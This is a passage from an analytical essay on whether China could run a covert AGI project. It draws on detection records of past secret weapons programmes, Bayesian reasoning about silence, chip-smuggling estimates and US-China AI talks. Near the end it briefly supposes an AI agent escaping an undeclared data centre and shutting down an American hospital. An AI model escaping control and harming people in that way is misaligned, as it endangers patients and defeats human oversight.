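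The hidden project also loses chips over time, however. If half of them fail every five years, 100,000 become 25,000 by 2040, and a hundredfold gain in efficiency leaves it with only 25 times the effective compute it started with. Another commenter expects undeclared compute to shrink during a long halt as officials retire and their successors change their minds, somebody leaks, owners are tempted to sell to a buy-back scheme, and intelligence agencies learn more. The commenter who puts the chance of discovery at over 70% expects the other powers, having already blown up their own chip-making machines, to bomb whatever they find, and thinks that this prospect would deter China from trying.

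His case for a halt depends heavily on that 70%, and the paper's claim that the covert branch would fail depends on a similar judgement about detection. Neither he nor the paper supports that judgement with a record of how often and how soon spies have found such projects.

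## Past secret weapons programmes and what rivals knew of them

Secret weapons programmes offer some evidence of how soon spies or inspectors would find a hidden AI project, since there are no past AI cases to go by. In the best-documented cases, the rival government usually suspected that a programme existed but was badly wrong about how far it had got. These are the main programmes that really existed.

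| Programme | Work began | Size | When rivals found out | What told them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1945 | Hundreds of thousands of workers | September 1949 | Radioactive dust from the first test |
| Soviet biological weapons | Expanded from late 1971 | 40–50 sites | October 1989 | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | About 27,000 staff | Mid-1991 | A defector, then inspectors |
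| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | One reactor | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 or 2007 | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | Some time before September 2009 | Several years of intelligence work |

### The Soviet atomic bomb

American officials knew that Stalin was trying to build a bomb but misjudged his progress. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates. In October 1946, analysts predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953. As they did more work, they moved towards the later date, and by July 1948 they considered mid-1953 most likely and mid-1950 the earliest possibility. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the memorandum that gave President Truman these dates, also said that the project's exact status was impossible to determine. Analysts repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949, five days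 before the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

The analysts' main error was to treat prewar geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union, as a firm limit on the programme. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for about 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts worked this out, but they trusted the ore estimate, which was too low to support such a programme. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that the Americans didn't know about.

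In a report of March 1948, analysts also relied heavily on the belief that Western export controls were working. Until at least 1950, they thought the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, says that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Analysts today could repeat both mistakes by assuming that chip controls are working and that nobody has stolen any model weights.

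The Air Force detected the test because it had prepared to look for one. By the spring of 1949 it was flying aircraft with special filters across the North Pacific, and on 3 September one of them picked up radioactive particles. The system's previous 111 alerts had all had natural causes, but more flights and laboratory work confirmed that these particles came from a nuclear test. On 20 September the CIA's estimates office issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later.

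The surprise of the first Soviet atomic test contributed to NSC 68, the US government paper of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. Stalin had kept the bomb project secret partly to avoid provoking such a response. The secrecy delayed the response by a few years but probably made it stronger.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological programme is the closest precedent for a secret defection. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in written testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that the leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971 and signed the treaty banning such weapons in April 1972. In the covert branch, China similarly starts diverting chips a year before it signs. Britain's draft of the biological weapons treaty had provided for on-site inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed them.

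Few people knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that it was more secret than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal. Even within the General Staff, probably only a handful of people knew of the planned expansion. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover story.

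Western governments still had suspicions, especially after anthrax broke out downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) publicly accused Moscow of developing and producing biological weapons. It was right about the weapons and the cause of the outbreak, but it repeated reports of hundreds of deaths, while later investigators could document fewer than 70. It also acknowledged that peaceful and military research on disease were "virtually indistinguishable". In a declassified paper, the CIA conceded that the available data did not firmly link the biological agents it suspected to the field tests it knew about.

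The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. By then the programme had 40 to 50 facilities, and its reserve factories could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to.

The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after the West found out about it. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published Kremlin papers showing that officials decided to keep up the cover story even though they knew what Pasechnik could reveal. The American and British ambassadors protested on 14 May 1990, and in August the Soviet foreign minister prepared to tell his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which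 Western leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, but talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified. If China expects discovery to bring only a protest and some new inspections, this case supports that expectation.

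The documents also show Soviet officials lying to one another. Gorbachev knew the programme existed, but the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry gave him a very selective account, and Leitenberg says the military habitually lied to the Politburo. A leader who signs an AI agreement may likewise not know everything his own agencies have withheld, and may not be able to make them stop.

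### Iraq's enrichment plants

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha while Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium there. The inspectors checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done that in any country.

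In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay describe what they and other inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War. The programme had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion. Iraqi officials said they had chosen secret enrichment because Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. The Arms Control Association notes that Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment before the raid, so the bombing may have hastened a decision Iraq would have made anyway. The case is still a warning about Plan B in *AI 2040*, because sabotaging a known project can lead a country to hide the next one.

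Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The Manhattan Project had used it. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts ruled it out for Iraq because it was slow and inefficient. But Iraq had cheap electricity to spare, and modern electronics had made the method more practical. Export controls did not cover the parts because the method was obsolete. Iraq ordered the huge iron cores from Europe in a rough form that disguised their purpose, then machined them at home.

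The plant at Tarmiya was easy to see, with a 175-megawatt substation and a main building 120 metres long. During the war, American planners thought it might make centrifuges or missiles. An American plane diverted from another mission happened to hit it with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying equipment out, and the Americans concluded that the building mattered. They learned what it was for only after a defector described the project and inspectors looked at the wiring.

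In June 1991 the inspectors carried out what Davis and Kay believe was the first no-notice inspection anywhere. Guards kept them out, but from a water tower the inspectors saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back, and colleagues drove round and photographed the magnets on board. Iraq then admitted to the programme, which it had hidden for nine years. Inspectors with the right to go anywhere and intelligence to guide them had uncovered it in a few weeks.

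Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. That estimate may be too short, because only eight of the 70 planned separators were running and the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4% when a bomb needs about 90%. But American intelligence had erred much more in the other direction. In November 1990 it judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a bomb until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal weapons programme.

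### Syria and Fordow

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had seen the building in satellite pictures but couldn't tell what it was, because the Syrians had disguised its shape with extra walls and a false roof. In the spring of 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's. American analysts were then confident that the building was a reactor, but they had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, since nobody had found a plant to extract the plutonium. President Bush declined to bomb it for that reason, and Israel destroyed it that September.

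Iran built the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France followed the work in secret. Iran declared the plant to the IAEA in September 2009, presumably because it realised they knew, and the three countries announced it publicly a few days later. The plant was too small to fuel a power station but large enough to make material for a bomb. The disclosure helped bring about new United Nations sanctions in 2010, but Iran still enriched uranium at Fordow. It accepted limits on the plant in 2015 and lost the use of it, at least for a time, when American aircraft bombed it in 2025.

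In both cases intelligence services found the site before it had produced anything. The buildings were large and fixed, and the services had modern satellites to watch them. They also had some luck, at least in Syria.

### Programmes that didn't exist

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American analysts estimated that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. They based this on what Soviet factories could produce, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the high estimates by boasting about his missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, analysts had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was about four. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

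In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Bush administration used these assessments to argue for the invasion of March 2003, but searches afterwards found no significant weapons stockpiles. In its report to the president, the WMD Commission (2005) concluded that the assessments were all wrong.

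In 1991 analysts had been surprised by how much Iraq had hidden, and they overcorrected. They assumed it was hiding something again and began to require proof that it wasn't. Iraq had bought strong aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets, and they exactly matched the tubes in rockets it had declared in 1996. Analysts called this explanation a cover story and took it as further evidence of deceit. But Iraq would have given the same explanation if it were true, so the explanation was not evidence of a nuclear programme. The main source on mobile biological laboratories, codenamed Curveball, had made his story up.

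Agencies can also overestimate one rival while underestimating another. *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, another chapter of the commission's report, notes that agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq had a biological programme, for which investigators later found no direct evidence, but did not know how ambitious al-Qaeda's work in Afghanistan was.

The Soviet Union may also have wrongly believed that its rival had a secret programme. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but for more than a year afterwards American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish", though his interviews with former officials persuaded him that it had no effect on Soviet policy. Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme with him, thinks the general in charge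 of that programme probably did tell colleagues that the American closure was a lie. Either way, people who wanted a secret programme could use suspicion of the other side's to argue for it.

### How quickly spies find things

The record allows a rough estimate of how hard these programmes were to find. Leaving out the Soviet bomb project, which everyone knew existed, the programmes stayed hidden for about 18 years in the Soviet biological case, nine in Iraq, six in Syria and at most three at Fordow. That makes four discoveries in about 36 years of hiding, or 11% a year. The 70% chance of discovery over ten years in the argument for a halt implies the same annual rate.

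The match is partly luck, since the figure changes with small decisions about how to count. Dating the West's discovery of the Soviet programme to 1979, when the Sverdlovsk outbreak raised suspicions, gives a rate of about 15%. A different history in Iraq would move the figure in the opposite direction, because without a war and the inspections that followed, its programme might have stayed hidden for several more years.

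A more serious problem is that the sample contains only programmes that somebody found. An undiscovered programme would add years of hiding to the calculation but no discovery. One such programme lasting 20 years would lower the rate to 7%, and two would lower it to about 5%. Nobody knows how many undiscovered programmes there were. More archival research can't fix this, because the best-hidden programmes left the fewest papers and their governments have the most reason to keep those papers closed. According to Zilinskas, all contemporary documents on the Soviet biological programme are still classified, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from scientists who chose to talk.

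Other biases work in the opposite direction. Spy agencies often keep their successes quiet to protect their sources, as the Americans did for years over Fordow. Governments have also caught some programmes early and ended them by private pressure, as the United States did with South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s. Including more cases like these would raise the rate. The record of false alarms is also skewed, because people remember the ones that led to a war or an arms race and forget the suspicions that an analyst quietly dropped. The record is therefore good evidence that all three outcomes happen, but not of how common each one is.

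### What silence shows

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a covert project, and then hears nothing for three years. How reassured it should be depends on how likely it was to hear something if the project existed. If *p* is the initial probability, *d* the chance of detecting a real project in any one year, and *n* the number of silent years, then

$$P(\text{project}\mid\text{silence}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)^n}{p\,(1-d)^n + (1-p)}$$

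If a real project has a 30% chance of being detected each year, it has a 34% chance (0.7³) of staying hidden for three years. Three years without detection would then lower the probability that a project exists from 20% to about 8%, since 0.2 × 0.343 = 0.069 and 0.069 / (0.069 + 0.8) ≈ 0.08. With a 5% annual chance of detection, a real project has an 86% chance of staying hidden, and the probability falls only to about 18%. At the historical rate of 11%, it falls to 15%.

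These figures are illustrations, and the formula assumes that the project was already under way when the three years began and that there are no false alarms. But it shows what went wrong over Iraq both times. In 1990 analysts treated silence as strong evidence that there was no programme, even though their chance of detecting one was low. In 2002 some of them treated missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. In the formula, silence never raises the probability of a project, and leaves it unchanged only when *d* is zero. Soviet intelligence could have applied the formula to the supposed American biological programme, which it never located in about 20 years. Even a 5% yearly chance of finding it would have reduced a 20% suspicion to 8%.

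In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The missing papers were evidence because scientists with nothing to hide would have kept publishing. If a group of leading AI researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs at the same time, it would be reasonable to ask why.

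Governments don't know their own chance of detecting a secret project, so finding nothing is weaker evidence that none exists. Suppose officials think the annual chance of detection is equally likely to be 30% or 5%. After ten years without a detection, the probability that a project exists is about 7%. Using the average rate, 17.5%, would give less than 4%. The estimates differ because a project that has gone undetected for ten years is probably one that officials are bad at detecting. By then, if the project exists, there is about a 95% chance that the lower rate is the true one.

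A scenario like *AI 2040* stipulates whether inspectors find the hidden chips, so however plausible the story is, it can't measure how good real inspectors are. A trial could help measure that. While developing its system for detecting nuclear tests, the United States collected radioactive samples after its own explosions. Similarly, a government worried about hidden AI projects could build a data centre under a false name, tell only a few people, and see how long its own analysts took to find it. Hiding a data centre in China might be harder or easier than hiding one at home, so the result would need adjusting, but it would be better than a guess.

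### How AI compares

A covert AI project of the size described in *AI 2040* could be detected in some of the same ways as a nuclear programme. Its chip purchases would leave sales records, and its electricity demand would be about twice the capacity of the substation at Tarmiya. It would need one or more large buildings, and specialists whose absence colleagues might notice. Western intelligence located some of Stalin's German scientists in 1946 because they wrote home from the same Moscow post office box.

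But seeing a building is less useful when thousands of others look like it. A data centre has many more innocent uses than a uranium plant, so an inspector who finds an AI data centre still has to find out what it is computing. Biology has the same problem, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. American planners could see Tarmiya but misunderstood it, even though Iraq had only one other plant like it, a copy in the north.

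Software leaves less trace than hardware. An improved algorithm needs no factory, a stolen model fits on a few disks, and a state could rent computing power abroad through front companies or spread the work over many ordinary data centres. Splitting up the work would slow training, though, and the owners of rented machines may ask questions. These methods would suit a project mainly meant to run a stolen model more than one that had to train its own. Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power a project needs, whereas Iraq could not make its magnets much smaller.

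Plan A would give inspectors powers they lacked in most of the old cases, so it would be wrong to apply the 11% rate to it directly. Iraq in the summer of 1991 is the better comparison. Iraq had just lost a war, yet it still fired on inspectors and held a team of them in a car park for four days. China could tell inspectors to leave, since it would not have been defeated.

The comparison is least reliable for what happens when a project succeeds. Radioactive dust that drifted across the Pacific revealed the first Soviet bomb test, but an AI model can finish training without any such signal. Rivals also had time to respond after the 1949 test. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. A state that had trained a dangerous AI could start running copies the same day on any suitable chips it controlled.

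## What is known about China's real AGI efforts

The covert branch of *AI 2040* assumes that Chinese leaders want AGI enough to break a treaty for it. Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this assumption. Beijing has published plans for very capable AI, and Chinese buyers have smuggled hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into the country. But none of this evidence specifically indicates a secret national project, and most of the signs people cite would look much the same without one.

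### What Beijing has published

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) uses eight years of official documents to argue that China's leaders are serious about AGI. Johnson is a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. The government's 2017 AI plan included general AI among its research topics. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a strategic lever in competition between countries. The city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new AGI institute in 2020, and in 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, followed in August with "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy.

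Other commentators have often read these policies as a plan to use AI in factories, hospitals and offices. AI Plus supports this reading, since its main numerical targets are for adoption. The State Council wants uptake of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it set no target for AI capability. The party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, also call for China to lead in industrial applications of AI.

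Translation adds to the confusion, because *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the phrase that Johnson translates as AGI, can also mean general-purpose AI, which ChatGPT arguably is already. In 2023 Anhui province co-hosted a national competition under that name for more than 300 teams, with subsidies for winners who set up locally. The competition seems to have been aimed more at useful software than at a machine as capable as people.

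Johnson answers that Beijing expects research and application to support each other, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. He is probably right, and this narrows the disagreement. In the system he describes, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance build the models. That is an ambitious industrial policy, but in a crash programme the state would take over the best researchers and most of the new chips, as it does in *AI 2027*, leaving the companies little to compete with.

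Beijing's choices when its goals conflict are better evidence than its plans. In July 2025 the United States lifted its restrictions on selling China the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, but China then restricted imports of it, according to Epoch AI. Something similar seems to have happened with the stronger H200. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for it as China tried to build up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected AGI to decide the future within two or three years would probably buy every chip it could. Beijing seems willing to accept less compute now in return for a stronger chip industry later. Bessent has an interest in playing down American chip sales, but the H20 restrictions are consistent with his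 account.

Policy documents can show that China has a motive to run a secret AGI project, but not whether it is running one, because its officials would keep such a project out of these documents.

### How much compute China has

A secret project would need chips. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China newsletter ChinaTalk, the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count the chips that Chinese users could access by every route.

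| Route | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague separately estimated how much compute China's companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, though Zakaria trusts the figure only to within an order of magnitude. The estimate is 14% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counted worldwide, close to the 12% that *AI 2027* assumed for mid-2026.

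More than a third of the total is rented chips, many of them in Southeast Asia. These would be poorly suited to a covert project, because a foreign owner could notice the work or cut the customer off. The US Commerce Department also moved to restrict such rentals in November 2026. Excluding rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100e. The 500,000 hidden in the *AI 2040* branch would be 28% of that, and Chinese companies could hardly lose so many chips today without outsiders noticing. China might have 20 million H100e by 2029, and 500,000 would be 2.5% of that, so the branch is more plausible in 2029 than today.

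Counting chips won't reveal a hidden stock of this size, because the range for ChinaTalk's total is 3 million H100e wide, six times the stock in the branch. An official figure doesn't help much either. One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second) at the end of 2025. An H100 can do about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic or two in 8-bit, so the figure is equivalent to about 1.6 million or 0.8 million H100s, depending on which precision the officials meant. The higher number is close to Zakaria's count of chips inside China, but an official total would presumably leave out anything secret.

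The H100e is also a crude unit. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, but Zakaria says it is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. He also doubts that Chinese chips always perform as advertised. A covert project that had to train its own models would get less from H20s or Huawei chips than their H100e totals suggest, at least for some of the work.

### Who buys smuggled chips

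Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had physically entered China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch calls this about a third of China's compute, but its figure for China's total compute leaves out rented chips, which ChinaTalk includes.

Epoch estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. First, its researchers collected indictments and news reports about diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Half of that comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. To account for unreported smuggling, the researchers used a central guess that about a quarter comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, they multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number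 of chips each might sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000. The agreement is some reassurance, but both results depend heavily on guesses about unobserved sales.

Trade statistics also suggest that many chips got through. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. China published the larger figure itself, though a government trying to hide a stockpile would have reason not to.

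The buyers mostly seem to be ordinary businesses. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and American reporters found dozens of dealers offering them online. One broker arranged a $120 million order for an electrical appliance company, and the order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation. The American think tank CNAS (2025) reports that several Chinese resellers and start-ups said the chips were easy to get. The managers of a secret state project would probably avoid dealers who advertise and talk to journalists.

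Some buyers arrange their own imports, and outsiders know much less about them. Epoch's central guess is that 18% of smuggled chips, or about 120,000 H100e, bypass the dealers. A single hidden project that received all of these would have only a quarter of the compute in the branch. This isn't a firm limit, since the state could buy through front companies or take chips from businesses later. But the smuggling is evidence that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips and that their government doesn't stop them, and both would be true without a secret project.

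The focus on smuggling may also be misplaced, because a state that wanted to hide chips would probably start with those made in China. These chips never cross a border, so no foreign prosecutor investigates when they go missing, and ChinaTalk counts twice as many of them as smuggled chips.

### Five possible signs

Chip purchases are a weak sign of a covert AGI project because companies and armies also want chips for other purposes. In November 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, reported that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Armies can use such chips for intelligence, planning or drones without trying to build AGI. A large batch of chips that left a factory and never reached an identifiable user would be stronger evidence.

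Electricity use is good evidence of a site's size but not of what its machines are computing. Quartz reports that Chinese firms planned to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres in the western deserts, an average of about 3,200 per site. A single building with 500,000 H100s would hold more than 150 times as many chips and would stand out among these sites, though less so among the largest commercial data centres. The project could instead spread its chips over 150 ordinary-looking sites, but training would be slower.

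A halt in publishing is harder to interpret now than it was in 1942, when missing papers on fission alerted a Soviet physicist. AI researchers now often stop publishing when they join a company that keeps its methods secret. Johnson mentions that the investment firm Shanda recruited Dai Jifeng, a professor at Tsinghua University, to build an AGI venture. If Dai published less afterwards, competition would be enough to explain it. Competition would not explain a wave of departures from several companies with no new employer announced, so such a wave is probably the best of the five signs.

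Procurement records help analysts follow known work, but a secret project would avoid public tenders. The records can also lead analysts to mistake military AI for AGI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of a joint report on Chinese models to the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Links like this help in judging what the military could do with AI, but they are weak evidence of an AGI project, since any modern military would want help with hacking and cyber defence.

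Secrecy rules are also weak evidence of a hidden project. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. They could have been protecting a hidden project, but they would have given the same advice to protect trade secrets or prevent arrests. In another example, *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site 观察者网, reports that the leader of a US-China Economic and Security Review Commission delegation complained that it could not get many of the meetings it wanted when it visited China in July 2026. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in American policy and sees little to gain from letting technology executives speak frankly to it.

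An ordinary AI boom produces all five of these signs, because companies buy chips, build data centres, hire professors, sell to the army and guard their secrets. The signs therefore can't be treated as independent evidence of a covert project. Suppose each is one and a half times as likely if such a project exists. If they were independent, all five together would be 1.5^5, or 7.6, times as likely, and a 5% suspicion would rise to 29%. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the suspicion should rise only to about 7%.

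### Is China's best work hidden?

Michael Kuiken, who led that delegation, said at a conference in May 2025 that China was doing better than Americans thought, according to The Washington Times (2025). "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said, adding that Americans should always assume this.

Kuiken is right in the sense that AI companies in both countries have unreleased models, which can be several months ahead of what the public can use. But he drew his lesson from the sudden progress of DeepSeek, which worked fairly openly and let anyone download its model. The fact that Americans underestimated such a company is a better reason to read more Chinese research than to believe in a hidden project.

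Later evidence makes a much stronger hidden model less likely. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee found that publishing model weights was a deliberate, state-backed Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Chinese companies would have less need to extract capabilities from American models if they could learn from a better Chinese one. This isn't conclusive, because a secret state project might refuse to share its model with them. But that project would then have had to overtake the companies while they kept most of the country's chips.

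The main problem with Kuiken's rule is that it applies "at all times." Whether China releases a strong model or a weak one, the rule assumes that it is keeping a better one secret, so no release could count against the assumption. American analysts reasoned about Iraq in much the same way in 2002.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

Six months before Kuiken's remarks, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the USCC's 2024 report, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. AI and data-centre companies would receive multiyear government contracts, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating,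 the highest priority for military orders. Kuiken later put the cost at $10–30 billion over several years.

The commission's own findings aren't strong evidence of this emergency. It judged that the United States led in AI models, total compute and cloud services, and, together with its allies, in advanced chips. It described numerous Chinese efforts, some led by the government and others "ostensibly private". Its key findings mention no Chinese programme like the one it wanted America to start. UA.News reports that in November 2026, when Kuiken was its vice chair, the commission still considered the gap in computing power significant.

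Supporters could reply that a country should invest in its lead before losing it. Bessent also calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This argument would be reasonable if China's plans didn't depend on what America does.

An American belief that China is hiding an AGI project would probably make such a project more likely. If the United States announced a race to AGI because of that belief, Chinese officials who wanted a crash programme could point to a rival that openly planned to win. They would also have a reason to hide the programme, because the Americans might sabotage it. American analysts who then found signs of concealment would conclude that they had been right all along. The arms build-up that followed the imagined missile gap shows that acting on such a belief can be costly even when the rival is far behind.

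Kuiken told his audience that such fears were misplaced because an AI arms race was basically already going on. That doesn't answer the objection, since a new programme could make the race faster or more secretive.

A simple calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Let *p* be the chance that China starts a crash programme if America doesn't, and *q* the chance if America does. Suppose an American programme brings a benefit *B* when China would have started anyway, and a cost *C* when it provokes a Chinese programme that would not otherwise have begun. Ignoring other costs, it is worthwhile only if

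$$pB > (q-p)\,C$$

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 30%, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. If Beijing has already largely decided to pursue AGI, as Johnson's reading suggests, then *p* might be 50% and *q* 60%, and the benefit would only have to be more than a fifth of the cost. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two readings of Chinese policy matter so much. China's reluctance to buy American chips suggests that it has not yet started a crash programme, so an American one could still do a lot of harm. The formula also leaves out the danger that America loses control of AI built in a hurry, which would weaken the case for an American programme.

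Officials could act on Kuiken's worry without starting a race. Better protection for American model weights and better counts of Chinese chips would be useful whether or not China has a secret project, and neither gives Beijing much reason to speed up. Security should probably come first. *The Washington Times* reports that Gladstone AI, after interviewing laboratory staff, intelligence officers and others, concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If that is true, speeding up American work would also speed up China's.

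### The dialogue since September 2026

The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, as Xi ended a visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both this name and the one in the Chinese text, "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

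Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up the channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff. He suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In early November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

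Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put this in a written statement, but the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi telling Trump that AI should remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said during the trip that he opposed any global regulation that would stifle AI. The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

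None of these measures would uncover a covert project. Pre-release tests apply only to models meant for release, and inspectors cannot verify an oral promise about military decisions. Plan A would require Chinese inspectors inside American data centres by about 2030, which goes far beyond current cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations will allow.

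The incident channel could still matter if a secret project had an accident. For example, an AI agent might escape from an undeclared Chinese data centre and shut down an American hospital. Beijing might expose the project by using the channel, but if it stayed silent, Washington might mistake the accident for an attack.

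## Scenario sets by governments, institutes and companies

A branching story changes one thing at the branch point so that readers can see what difference it makes. Governments and institutes more often write a set of parallel scenarios that all start from the present but differ in several assumptions, so readers can't tell which assumption led to which outcome. A set is more useful for testing policies. Officials ask how an existing policy would do in each scenario and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them.

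This test covers only the dangers that the scenario set includes. A British government set has no secret national project, while a European set has two. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published scenarios about China, and both have a commercial interest in the policies they discuss.

### Britain's five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British departments five scenarios to use for any policy. The office wrote them with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry to update a set from 2023.

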